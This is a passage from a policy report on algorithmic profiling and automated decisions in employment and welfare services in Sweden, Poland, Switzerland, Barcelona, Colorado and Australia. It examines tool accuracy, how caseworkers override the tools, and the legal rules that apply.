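| With disabilities | 81% | 80% | 13% | 79% |
| Without disabilities | 64% | 52% | 38% | 28% |
| Born in another country | 73% | 67% | 24% | 48% |
| Born in Sweden | 61% | 48% | 46% | 20% |
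| Young people | 56% | 44% | 53% | 19% |

The last column is approximate. The agency had not kept the original data, so Berman and colleagues reconstructed these rates from rounded figures, with a margin of three to five percentage points.

The figures imply that of 100 disabled job seekers, about 91 were still unemployed after six months. The tool classified 79 of them as needing support and missed the other 12. It also recommended support for seven of the nine who had found work. Its accuracy was 81%, but selecting the same number of people at random would have been almost as accurate. The tool classified nearly all disabled job seekers as needing support and hardly distinguished between them.

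This protects someone like Ruth from being left to search alone. However, "suitable for Rusta och matcha" and "needs in-depth support" counted as the same answer in the test, so it doesn't show how often the tool wrongly judged disabled people too far from the labour market for the programme. That mistake may be the more likely one for Ruth. Berman and colleagues found no published test that separates the two answers.

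In-depth support can be right for a person with complex health problems, who may need much more than help with applications, but it helps only if somebody follows up. Arbetet's *Fler fysiska möten på Arbetsförmedlingen* (2026) reports that the parliamentary ombudsman criticised the agency over a disabled woman who waited 24 weeks for contact and was then passed from one caseworker to another. In March 2026 the agency reorganised its work to offer more in-person meetings to people far from the labour market, with the same caseworker as far as possible. It estimates that 250,000 to 300,000 people belong to this group, and about 5,000 staff will work with them.

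People who cannot register online or attend a remote meeting, including some disabled people, start at a local office instead.

The accuracy figures have another weakness. When the agency checked case files by hand, 20–25% contained notes about a job or full-time studies that were missing from its registers. The tool was therefore trained on data that wrongly showed some people as unemployed, and the accuracy test probably contained the same error. Rambjer writes that the agency updated the tool in April 2023 because it performed poorly. The figures in the table don't apply to the newer version, which may make different errors.

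It wasn't clear that a more complicated model was worth using, either. The agency also tried a simple linear model, which was 66% accurate, and a combination of a decision tree and linear models, which was 74% accurate. These models predicted how long someone would be unemployed, so the comparison with the neural network may not be exact. Still, a caseworker could have explained either of them to a job seeker far more easily than the neural network.

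### Whether the programme helps

A wrong refusal does a job seeker little harm if the programme wouldn't have helped her, but the evidence on whether it helps is disputed. Svenskt Näringsliv, the employers' confederation, argues that an evaluation by IFAU, the government's labour market research institute, presents very uncertain results as proof of no effect. The confederation estimated the effect on people who took part, rather than on everyone offered a place, and found that 24 of 30 estimates were positive. Several were clearly above zero, but the others could be due to chance.

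The confederation is an interest group that has long taken part in the debate about the programme, so its estimates need independent checking. If they are right, the programme helps people closer to the labour market most, but the tool is more likely to exclude them because their prospects look too good.

### When caseworkers depart from the recommendation

The agency's current notice describes the recommendation as one part of the caseworker's comprehensive assessment. The rules in 2022 gave it much more weight. If the tool had recommended that someone look for work alone or receive intensive support, a caseworker needed a committee's approval to place that person in Rusta och matcha instead. The agency strongly advised caseworkers against refusing the programme to anyone the tool had recommended for it, but they could refuse if they recorded a reason.

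It was therefore easier for a caseworker to keep someone out of the programme than to let her in. This was a reasonable way to control spending, but it made exclusion errors harder to correct than inclusion errors. A caseworker who thought Ruth would do well with a provider had to persuade colleagues who had never met her. The caseworker could instead correct Ruth's data and run the tool again, or offer intensive support, which needed no approval if the tool's result was that Ruth should search alone.

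Rambjer studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Caseworkers recorded 3,161 departures from a recommendation for the programme. They didn't have to record a reason when they departed from other recommendations, so this number is not an override rate. For the other recommendations, Rambjer inferred the decision from whether the person started a programme within three months.

Rambjer mainly asked whether caseworkers improved on the tool. Suppose a caseworker tells 60 of 100 job seekers to search alone. Rambjer worked out which 60 the tool would have picked and compared how many in each group would find work without help. If more of the caseworker's 60 would find work, the caseworker was better than the tool at keeping help for those who needed it. Some of the tool's 60 had actually gone into a programme, so nobody knows how they would have managed alone. Rambjer could estimate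 this because the booking system assigned caseworkers more or less at random, and some caseworkers sent far more people to search alone than others.

The caseworkers did slightly worse than the tool. Among people they told to search alone, the employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been with the tool's choices, and only a fifth of caseworkers did better than the tool. Job seekers whose caseworkers departed from the tool more often were also less likely to be employed within six months.

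Poor judgement probably doesn't explain all of this. When caseworkers recorded that they had refused the programme because someone had a good chance of finding work, they chose better than random selection would have. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers also had other aims. For example, they gave more support to people born in Sweden, whom the tool had recommended less often than their prospects justified. This partly offset a bias in the tool, but employment fell among people born in Sweden and did not change among immigrants.

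The study is strong evidence against assuming that decisions improve on average when a human can override an algorithm. It is weaker evidence about disabled people. Rambjer left out local offices because they do not assign caseworkers at random, so she missed many people who need help in person. Her main measure was full-time employment, defined as earning at least 75% of the minimum wage in retail. If a caseworker's decision helped Ruth into a half-time job that she could keep, that decision might count as a failure under this measure.

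The agency had earlier compared caseworkers with its simple linear model. The model identified about 60% of the people who would be unemployed for a long time, while caseworkers identified about 10%. The model also gave more false alarms, about 15% compared with 3%. Caseworkers seem to have been reluctant to predict a bad outcome, which could leave a person without help for months. But Berman and colleagues found no study that compared caseworkers' decisions with and without the deployed tool.

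### What job seekers learn about the decision

Caseworkers explain the decision in a meeting, and the job seeker also receives it in writing. With the first version of the tool, the case management system produced a standard text, which the agency told caseworkers not to change. The text said that the agency had compared the job seeker's information with statistics, named the support that would suit them, and listed the four factors that had contributed most.

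The letter listed factors such as "your city of residence" and "working time", without explaining whether they had raised or lowered the person's score. If Ruth received such a letter, she couldn't tell whether applying for full-time jobs would have changed the result. She also wouldn't learn her score, how close it was to the cut-off or how often the tool was wrong for people like her. The agency had programmed the list to always put length of unemployment first, even if another factor had mattered more.

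Caseworkers saw ten factors but not the score. One told Berman and colleagues, "I absolutely think it is a black box." Without the score, caseworkers could not see whether a case was close, so they had little basis for deciding whether to challenge the result.

A job seeker who disagrees with a referral to the programme can explain why, and the caseworker should take her reasons into account. If she still refuses, she may lose benefits. It is unclear whether someone who wants a place and doesn't get one can formally appeal, and the agency's notice about the tool doesn't mention a way to appeal. In 2022 she could ask for another meeting at any time, and the agency would reassess her every six months if it had told her to search alone. A new meeting could correct a wrong entry in her data, but she would probably meet a different caseworker. If she didn't know she could ask for a meeting, she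 might wait half a year for the next assessment.

Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman, JO, has criticised the agency for keeping internal versions of decisions that differ from those it sends out. It isn't clear whether these include decisions about Rusta och matcha. The agency has promised that when someone asks for a decision, it will release the version it sent.

### The investigation of November 2026

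On 5 November 2026, Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, announced that it would investigate the tool. According to Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026), it will ask five questions:

1. Is the tool lawful?
2. Is it necessary?
3. How does it work?
4. Does it make automated decisions?
5. Have job seekers been told how the agency uses their data?

The authority acted after tips from the public and reports in the media. Kollega summarises claims in the newspaper Aftonbladet that job seekers do not learn that the agency has profiled them, that the tool is inaccurate, that caseworkers don't know how it works and that lawyers have resigned in protest. The claim about job seekers seems to conflict with the standard text used for the first version, which mentioned a comparison with statistics. But a person could read that text without realising that software had profiled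 her, and practice may have changed since then.

Six officials from the authority planned to spend 24 November at the agency. Dagens PS's *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas* reports that the agency must demonstrate the tool live and have technicians, lawyers and managers ready to answer questions. In the following weeks, the authority intends to interview caseworkers who use the tool every day. It will also examine whether the agency collects more data than it needs. The authority had reached no findings when it announced the investigation. Neither Kollega nor Lund's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI* (2026) reports a reply from the agency.

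The interviews with caseworkers could matter most. In Austria, the dispute over Article 22 of the GDPR depended on whether caseworkers really made the decision, and the court relied on their freedom to change a score. In 2022, Swedish caseworkers needed a committee's approval to admit someone the tool had not recommended. If that rule still applies, the agency will find it harder to argue that the tool only gives advice. The agency could also struggle to show necessity, since one of its own simpler models appeared to be more accurate than the neural network it chose.

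The agency says that it is allowed to profile job seekers because the work is in the public interest and part of its official authority. The government has been considering a new law on the agency's work. IMY's *Yttrande över Ny reglering för den arbetsmarknadspolitiska verksamheten (SOU 2025:74)* objects that the draft defines the permitted use of personal data by referring to "labour market policy activities" without explaining what these are.

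Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that another Swedish agency, the Social Insurance Agency, recently stopped using a model that selected people for fraud checks after journalists investigated it and the authority intervened. However, a tool that guides thousands of referrals is harder to switch off than a fraud model, because caseworkers would need another way to decide who gets a place.

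### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include systems used to assess whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services. The Act's introduction gives services for people who have lost their jobs as an example. Rusta och matcha probably falls into this category, although a court could decide that job coaching is not essential.

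An agency can avoid the high-risk label if its system only does a minor task, such as preparing a file for a human decision. But this exception does not cover a listed system that profiles people. The Swedish agency describes its use of the tool as profiling, so it could hardly rely on the exception.

The main duties would affect the tool in the following ways:

| Duty | What it would mean for the Swedish agency |
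|---|---|
| Human oversight | Caseworkers must understand the tool's limits, know about automation bias and be able to disregard or override its output. The agency must give them the training and authority to do so. |
| Information for users | The instructions for caseworkers must state how accurate the tool is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. |
| Notice to the person | The agency must tell job seekers that it uses a high-risk AI system to make or assist decisions about them. |
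| Impact assessment | Before using the system, a public body must assess which groups it could harm, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. |
| Right to an explanation | A person who is significantly and adversely affected by a decision can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. |

The human oversight duty does not expressly forbid a committee that approves overrides, but the committee would be hard to justify if it made caseworkers give up on cases where they knew the tool was wrong. The duty to state accuracy would also change the agency's practice, because Berman and colleagues found that it told neither caseworkers nor job seekers how accurate the first version of the tool was. If caseworkers had known that this version did barely better than random sorting for disabled people, they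 would have had good reason to rely more on the interview.

The Act gives job seekers a right to a clear and meaningful explanation, so a list of four factors would probably not be enough. But the right may still disappoint them. The Act does not require the agency to tell Ruth how far she was from the cut-off, and it does not entitle her to a new decision or an appeal.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Arbetsförmedlingen (2026) has supported the Swedish government inquiry's proposals for applying the Act, calling them well balanced.

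Job seekers may wait even longer for the AI Act's protections. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts systems already in use when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make even unchanged systems comply. If the agency keeps its current tool without major changes, the data protection authority's investigation could therefore affect job seekers years before the Act does.

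## What caseworkers do with algorithmic advice: Poland, Switzerland and Barcelona

Swedish caseworkers needed a committee's approval for some departures from their tool's recommendations. Polish caseworkers could change any result on their own but almost never did, while Swiss caseworkers largely ignored the forecasts they received. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the Polish caseworkers were too trusting or the Swiss too stubborn. The Polish and Swiss cases both come from general employment services, and both have ended.

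### Poland: 24 questions and three profiles

Poland introduced its system in 2014 and abolished it in 2019. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a caseworker interviewed each unemployed person and completed an electronic questionnaire with 24 questions. The software answered eight of them from existing records, including age, sex, education, disability and length of unemployment. The caseworker answered the other 16 from fixed lists. The software then turned the answers into points, calculated scores for "distance from labour market" and "job readiness", and suggested one of three profiles:

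| Profile | "Employment potential" | Share of unemployed people | Access to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | 2–5% | Limited, but including grants to start a business |
| II | Average | About two thirds | The widest range of services |
| III | Lowest | About 30% | No regular programmes, only special or outsourced ones where these existed |

The shares come from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by a group that monitors automated decisions, and differ from those the labour ministry had planned. Partly for economic reasons, the ministry had adjusted the formula until about 20% of a pilot group fell into profile I, 60% into profile II and 20% into profile III. It had not based the points on data about who found work, so the profiles were more a way of dividing up a budget than a forecast that could be tested against later events.

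Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that disabled people, single mothers and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III, AlgorithmWatch reports. Job centres rarely ran the special programmes, so most people in profile III had no support available. In one office, caseworkers met people in profile II up to once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year. One caseworker told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that with profile III, "I don't have to take care of them". She reasoned that someone who was ill and couldn't work would only waste time at the job centre, although vocational rehabilitation exists largely for people in that position.

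### What happened in the interview

The ministry advised caseworkers to hide the lists of possible answers because it feared that people would cheat. When caseworkers asked people what they were prepared to do to improve their chances of finding work, people had to guess that the list included part-time work, moving house and even working without a contract.

The lists also didn't allow conditional answers. If Ruth had said that she could commute for two hours on a good day, the caseworker would have had to decide whether that counted as a yes. Another question listed 22 obstacles to finding work, but not homelessness. Some caseworkers ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III regardless of the score.

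Caseworkers had to make these judgements quickly. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the caseworker's 16 questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes at most. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, which fills a working day with no breaks. At that speed, caseworkers probably didn't ask some of the questions.

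### The reported override rate of 0.58%

Caseworkers changed the suggested profile in only 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 ministry letter that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. AlgorithmWatch gives a similar figure, just under one in 100, but this is not independent confirmation, because the article's author, Jedrzej Niklas, had written a report on the system with Sztandar-Sztanderska for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The later *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) gives a higher estimate, below 4%. The figures may cover different years.

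Nearly half of caseworkers (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so at least that many knew they could. But in 2014 the average caseworker was responsible for 234 unemployed people. A caseworker who profiled each of them once and made changes at the reported rate would have changed only one or two profiles.

Changing a profile took time and could attract attention. The caseworker had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered every change. Caseworkers also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision, according to AlgorithmWatch. In its training material, the ministry told caseworkers they could change a profile if a person's attitude didn't seem to match his answers, which made the override partly a way to catch people who were lying. The ministry didn't encourage them to look for the software's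 mistakes.

The 0.58% figure does not include other ways that staff used their discretion. Caseworkers still had considerable influence over the result because they chose how to ask the questions and which answers to tick, so they could get a particular profile without overriding anything. Managers also used their discretion after profiling. Job centres with better employment results received money for staff bonuses, and one manager told staff to "pick raisins" by giving places meant for profile II to motivated people in profile I.

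### Why Poland ended the system

Override rates had little to do with the system's end. The ministry refused to publish the formula until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. Niklas notes in *Profiling the unemployed* that the interview questions had also become public only after the Panoptykon Foundation intervened. Unemployed people had no specific procedure for appealing a profile, although many complained under general administrative law.

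Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the profiling tool in the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided which personal data the tool could use. The government then abolished the system. By then the audit office had called profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the government's own evaluation had found that 44% of job centres considered the tool useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Yet caseworkers who found it useless had accepted nearly all its results.

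### How to read an override rate

A very low override rate could mean that a tool is nearly always right, or that staff have no time to find its mistakes, are afraid to correct them, or trust the tool too much. Such excessive trust is called automation bias, and it takes two forms. A caseworker may follow a wrong recommendation despite having evidence against it, or she may miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

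If a tool is wrong about a share *e* of people and staff change a share *o* of its results, they can correct at most *o/e* of its mistakes. Caseworkers changed the Polish software's result in 0.58% of cases. If the software was wrong about 5% of people, they could have corrected at most 12% of its mistakes, even if every change was right. They could have corrected half only if it was wrong about no more than 1.16% of people, and a five-minute questionnaire with no answer for homelessness is unlikely to have been that accurate.

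Polish overrides therefore almost certainly corrected few mistakes, but the arithmetic doesn't show why. An agency would need other data to tell the explanations apart:

| Explanation | What an agency should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| The tool is nearly always right | Caseworkers who assess the same people without seeing the result usually agree with it, and later events support it. |
| Staff lack time | Caseworkers who get longer appointments make more changes, and most of these are correct. |
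| Staff fear the consequences | Changes become more common when the agency drops the written justification, while caseworkers' private assessments stay the same. |
| Staff have automation bias | Even with enough time and nothing to fear, caseworkers accept wrong results planted in test cases that they judge correctly without the tool. |

The Polish ministry had records of profile changes and interview lengths, so it could have checked whether longer interviews led to more changes. A link would have been weak evidence, because caseworkers may spend longer on people whose cases are unusual. Giving randomly chosen offices longer appointments would have been a much better test.

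The available evidence from Poland suggests that working conditions matter at least as much as misplaced trust. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same tool, argues that research has focused too much on the limits of human thinking. It identifies four kinds of influence on how well staff can oversee an algorithm: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. An agency that attributes every oversight failure to automation bias may provide more training when its caseworkers need more time with each client.

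A higher override rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Suppose a tool is wrong about 200 of 1,000 people. In one office, caseworkers change 100 of its results, correcting 55 mistakes and introducing 45, which leaves 190 mistakes. In another office, they change only 30, correcting 27 mistakes and introducing 3, which leaves 176.

Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the tool. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) studied caseworkers in St. Louis who place homeless households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer. The researchers inferred the standard placement rule from past decisions, so the exceptions they studied were not overrides of software in use. Caseworkers made more exceptions to fill one kind of housing when people had recently moved out of it. They also made more on Mondays and early in the budget year,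 though this may only reflect staffing and the timing of new cases.

Pokharel and colleagues also model exceptions as a limited budget. For example, a caseworker may have one exception left for today and tomorrow. If she saves it for tomorrow, there is a 50% chance that it would do no good and a 50% chance that it would bring an average of ten extra weeks of stable housing. Saving it is therefore worth five weeks on average, and she should use it today only if it would bring more than that.

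If every possible gain doubled, the value of waiting would double too, and the caseworker would make exceptions just as often. The override rate in this model depends on how the gains are spread, so it can't be used to measure how much good the overrides do. When most gains are small but a few are very large, a sensible caseworker saves her exceptions for the rare cases. The model assumes a fixed limit on exceptions, which Polish caseworkers did not have, but someone who expects her supervisor to tolerate only a few changes a month faces much the same choice.

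### Switzerland: forecasts that caseworkers ignored

The Swiss employment service tested software that predicted how each client would do in the labour market after each available programme, and suggested the programme with the best forecast. This is more useful to a counsellor than a single probability of finding work, because it estimates which service would help Ruth most.

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a randomised experiment with the software. In the pilot offices, a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers used the forecasts, and the other half worked without them. All of them could still choose any programme. Because the assignment was random, a difference in outcomes between the two groups' clients would probably be due to the software and not to better caseworkers or easier cases.

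Caseworkers largely ignored the forecasts, so the experiment couldn't show whether following them would have brought more people into work. For example, if only five clients in 100 got a different programme because of the forecast, and the better choice raised each one's chance of employment by ten percentage points, the employment rate across all 100 would rise by half a percentage point. Most experiments are too small to detect a change of that size.

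Behncke and colleagues concluded that caseworkers need stronger incentives to follow such systems. This would help only if the forecasts were better than the caseworkers' own choices, which the experiment could not establish. A caseworker may have had good reasons not to follow a forecast, such as knowing that a client couldn't travel to the recommended course. Later evidence from other countries is mixed. In Rambjer's Swedish study, caseworkers did slightly worse than their tool when judged by employment, whereas a recent American trial found that staff made better decisions when they had a score, which they did not follow mechanically.

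### Barcelona: seven stages and few records

Caseworkers can also influence results before there is any recommendation for them to override. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with employers' vacancies. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The audit *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) examined about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so one person can appear many times.

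| Stage | What happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer sends a vacancy. | A set procedure for checking it for unfair requirements |
| 2 | The agency assigns it to one staff member. | A way to compare decisions between staff |
| 3 | She turns the requirements into search terms. | A record of the terms |
| 4 | TalentClue searches for and ranks candidates. | Access to the matching rules, and a record of the filters she used |
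| 5 | The platform returns a list of profiles. | A record of who was left out |
| 6 | She chooses a shortlist. | Reasons for including or rejecting people |
| 7 | The employer interviews candidates and decides. | Systematic data on what happened to them |

At first sight women and men did equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they were less likely than men to reach the shortlist for full-time and better-paid jobs:

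| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Galdón-Clavell treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, following an American guideline that has no equivalent in Spanish or EU law. The ratio for women aged 46–55 was also below this level, with 10.4% reaching a shortlist compared with 13.3% of men their age. The audit describes the gender gap as widening with age, but the pattern is uneven. The ratio was 0.94 for people aged 16–25, 0.87 for ages 26–35, 0.93 for ages 36–45 and 0.77 for the oldest group.

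The data included no candidates aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, searches may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them when preparing the data. The agency's records don't show which of these happened, and each would have very different consequences for a 58-year-old looking for work.

The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, which would narrow the gap in points even if nothing else changed. But the gap fell from about a third of the overall rate to about a seventh, so the lower rate can't be the whole explanation.

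The audit can't show whether the platform, the staff or differences between candidates caused the disparities. It had no data on skills or work experience. Disability isn't among the attributes it lists, so it offers no evidence on how someone like Ruth would fare. TalentClue's vendor did not disclose how the platform matches and ranks people or whether it had tested the platform for fairness. The platform lets staff filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did.

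An override rate can't be calculated here because, without the original ranking and the reasons for each choice, nobody can tell whether a staff member rejected the platform's best match or never saw it. Careful review at stage 6 also can't help a candidate whom the search left out at stage 4. Small disadvantages can add up across stages. If one group passes each of three stages at 90% of another group's rate, it passes all three at only about 73% of that group's rate (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

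Galdón-Clavell's organisation, Eticas, sells audits. The audit recommends continuous monitoring, possibly with help from outside evaluators, which Eticas could be paid to do. Her criticism of the missing records is still convincing, because an agency that doesn't record its search terms can't investigate a complaint about them.

### A trial in child protection

The best experimental evidence that staff can improve on a score comes from child protection, a very different service. In a Colorado county, teams of about five workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial there with 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. The trial randomised, by household, whether the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child.

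The score was based on the child's predicted risk of being placed in foster care within two years, which ranged from below 0.5% at the bottom of the scale to 48% at the top. The model had an AUC of 0.76. It relied mostly on the family's history with child protection services and did not use the new report. A team first heard the full report, then looked up the score and discussed the case until everyone agreed. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

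Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, a fall of 0.034 admissions per child from an average of 0.166. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068), and the margin of error runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them.

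The teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and they investigated no larger a share of high-scoring children when they had it. But with the tool, the children they decided not to investigate went on to have fewer harm-related hospital visits, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they did visit. Both results suggest that the teams were better at choosing which children to investigate.

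Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for what had changed. The teams' notes give this some support. When the score was available, they more often mentioned siblings or custody and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits were also concentrated in complex cases. A high score did not necessarily mean another visit would help. For instance, 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year. The teams may have been judging who would gain from an investigation, not just who was at greatest risk.

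The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been legally and practically impossible. The claim that teams with the score did better than the algorithm alone therefore rests on estimates. The study is also part of a research programme led by one of the tool's developers. The trial shows that staff can use a score without copying or ignoring it, although child protection differs greatly from job placement.

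### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can correct a mistake only if she has information that reveals it, time to consider that information and the power to act on it. Suppose a tool makes 100 mistakes and the caseworker could learn the facts that reveal 60 of them. If she has time to look properly at half of those cases, she finds 30 mistakes. If she feels free to change the result in half of these, she corrects 15. Doubling her time would double the corrections, but would not help the 40 people affected by mistakes she could not discover.

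Information that the tool lacks is the most useful, such as the new report that the Colorado teams had. In Poland, the caseworker's main source of extra information was the interview, but the software forced what was said in the interview into fixed answers.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this point from Georgia State University, where advisers received software alerts about students at risk. According to their notes, the advisers also considered money problems, career goals and personal circumstances. The researchers tested whether the advisers' actions were linked to students' later results in ways that the data available to an algorithm could not explain. They estimated that about two thirds of the actions were plausibly "expertly targeted". Passing this test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it.

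Those advisers also had time to meet students often. Five of them held 5,269 meetings with 520 students over four years, about ten per student. The advising programme raised the graduation rate in a randomised trial, but Georgia State was the only one of 11 institutions with significant benefits. The trial tested the programme as a whole, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the software. It would be unwise to expect similar results from a caseworker with 234 clients and four minutes for each interview.

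Caseworkers need to be free in practice, as well as formally, to overrule algorithmic advice. Polish caseworkers could formally change a profile, but the on-screen warning and fear of supervisors discouraged them. Austria's planned rules required caseworkers to change a score they disagreed with, which would at least have made disagreement a normal part of the job. Colorado's teams faced no penalty for disregarding the score, and their decisions had to be unanimous, so a worker with doubts could raise them with colleagues. Staff also need a reason to think a tool is worth consulting. Swiss caseworkers had full authority too, but most made little use of the advice.

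Feedback is useful more for learning whether decisions help people than for any immediate benefit. The Colorado teams seem to have made better decisions from the start, and Grimon and Mills found no sign that they improved with practice. The effect on injuries became known only because researchers later linked the decisions to hospital records. Without such data, a caseworker can be confidently wrong for years, and her agency can't tell whether her overrides help anyone. Barcelona Activa's staff don't systematically find out what happens to the people they put forward.

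Green (2022) argues that promises of human oversight can let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for an algorithm's harms. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that its planned oversight works and obtain democratic approval. This would be a demanding standard for a small vocational rehabilitation agency, but a trial could provide some of the evidence. For example, the agency could record each counsellor's assessment and the tool's advice on which clients should get an early follow-up call. Where they disagree, it could decide at random which to follow, and compare the results a year later. It should not do this with eligibility or a service that a client is entitled to, where a random decision could cause someone like Ruth to lose her plan.

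## Australia's automated benefit sanctions

Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, software can stop a job seeker's benefit before any public servant has asked why they missed an appointment. Polish and Swiss caseworkers, by contrast, could change a tool's result before it affected anyone. The framework applies to general employment services and to the specialist employment service for disabled people. It uses fixed rules rather than forecasts, and its failures occurred when the software applied those rules wrongly or kept applying them after the law had changed.

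### From a missed appointment to a lost payment

The Targeted Compliance Framework began in 2018 and enforces "mutual obligations", the tasks people must complete in return for income support. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, describes these tasks in the first of two reports, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). They include agreeing to a job plan, applying for a minimum number of jobs, attending appointments and accepting suitable work. Contracted organisations called providers set the tasks for most people. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the framework, while Services Australia pays the benefits and decides on penalties.

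The process has four steps:

1. Someone misses an obligation and receives a notice. She has five business days to give a valid reason or to re-engage, for example by calling her provider.
2. If she does neither, the software suspends her payment. She should then receive a "reconnection requirement", which tells her what to do to restore it. If she meets it within four weeks, she gets all the withheld money. If she doesn't, her payment may end.
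3. A failure without a valid reason can also bring a demerit, which moves her from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone. After three demerits, her provider interviews her to see whether she can manage her obligations. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If either finds that she can't manage them, she returns to the Green Zone.
4. If Services Australia finds that she can, she enters the Penalty Zone. Her next failure without a reasonable excuse costs her one week's payment and the one after that costs two. The third ends her payment, and she must reapply and go four weeks without money.

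Cancellation for persistent failures therefore usually takes eight missed obligations. But someone can lose their payment after a single missed appointment if they fail to reconnect within four weeks. The second route is more dangerous for a person who is in hospital or too depressed to open letters.

People on these benefits have little money in reserve. In mid-2025 the main unemployment payment was usually between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, compared with an estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult.

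According to DEWR, the framework applies to people with mutual obligations in three programmes: Workforce Australia, the general service; Inclusive Employment Australia, for disabled people; and Transition to Work, for young people. Some of its software faults also affected people in the former Disability Employment Services.

### Where a person has to look at the case

Providers review a case first, and they are not neutral, because the same organisation can set an appointment, report that a recipient missed it and judge whether their reason was good enough. Services Australia must assess the recipient's capability after five demerits and, in the Penalty Zone, must investigate whether they had a reasonable excuse before imposing a penalty. Since April 2022, the law has also required someone to consider whether cancelling the payment is appropriate.

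These checks can work. The second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), found that Services Australia had judged large numbers of people unable to meet their job plans and returned them to the Green Zone. But by then they usually had five demerits each, probably for not doing things they were unable to do.

The Ombudsman also found that providers gave Services Australia too little information for its assessments and investigations. Suppose Ruth lived in Australia and her provider booked all her meetings in the afternoon, when her fatigue is worst. If the provider never recorded her multiple sclerosis, the caseworker at Services Australia would see only five missed meetings.

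In the Penalty Zone, payments are suspended automatically, before the investigation. The Ombudsman concluded that this undermines a person's ability to challenge a penalty and recommended giving people five days to reconnect or explain before suspension. Someone who cannot afford phone credit or a bus fare will find it harder to prove that they had a reasonable excuse.

DEWR took little enforcement action against providers whose decisions it or Services Australia often overturned. It also rated these providers "moderate" on some criteria for which it had too little data to judge them.

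### The discretion that the software skipped

Before April 2022, the law required Services Australia to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone in the Penalty Zone who again failed to meet a requirement without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so a caseworker had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether the penalty was appropriate. For example, a caseworker might decide not to penalise someone who missed a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse but came in that afternoon.

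The agencies did not change the software. When a caseworker recorded that a recipient had no reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment at once. Caseworkers therefore assessed only the excuse. They did not consider whether to cancel the payment, and the software gave them no opportunity to do so.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced the mistake to the drafting of the law. DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021 Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and called a discussion "critically important". DEWR replied that it did not intend any change to existing processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. The agencies relied on DEWR's intention, although the text Parliament passed contained a broad new discretion.

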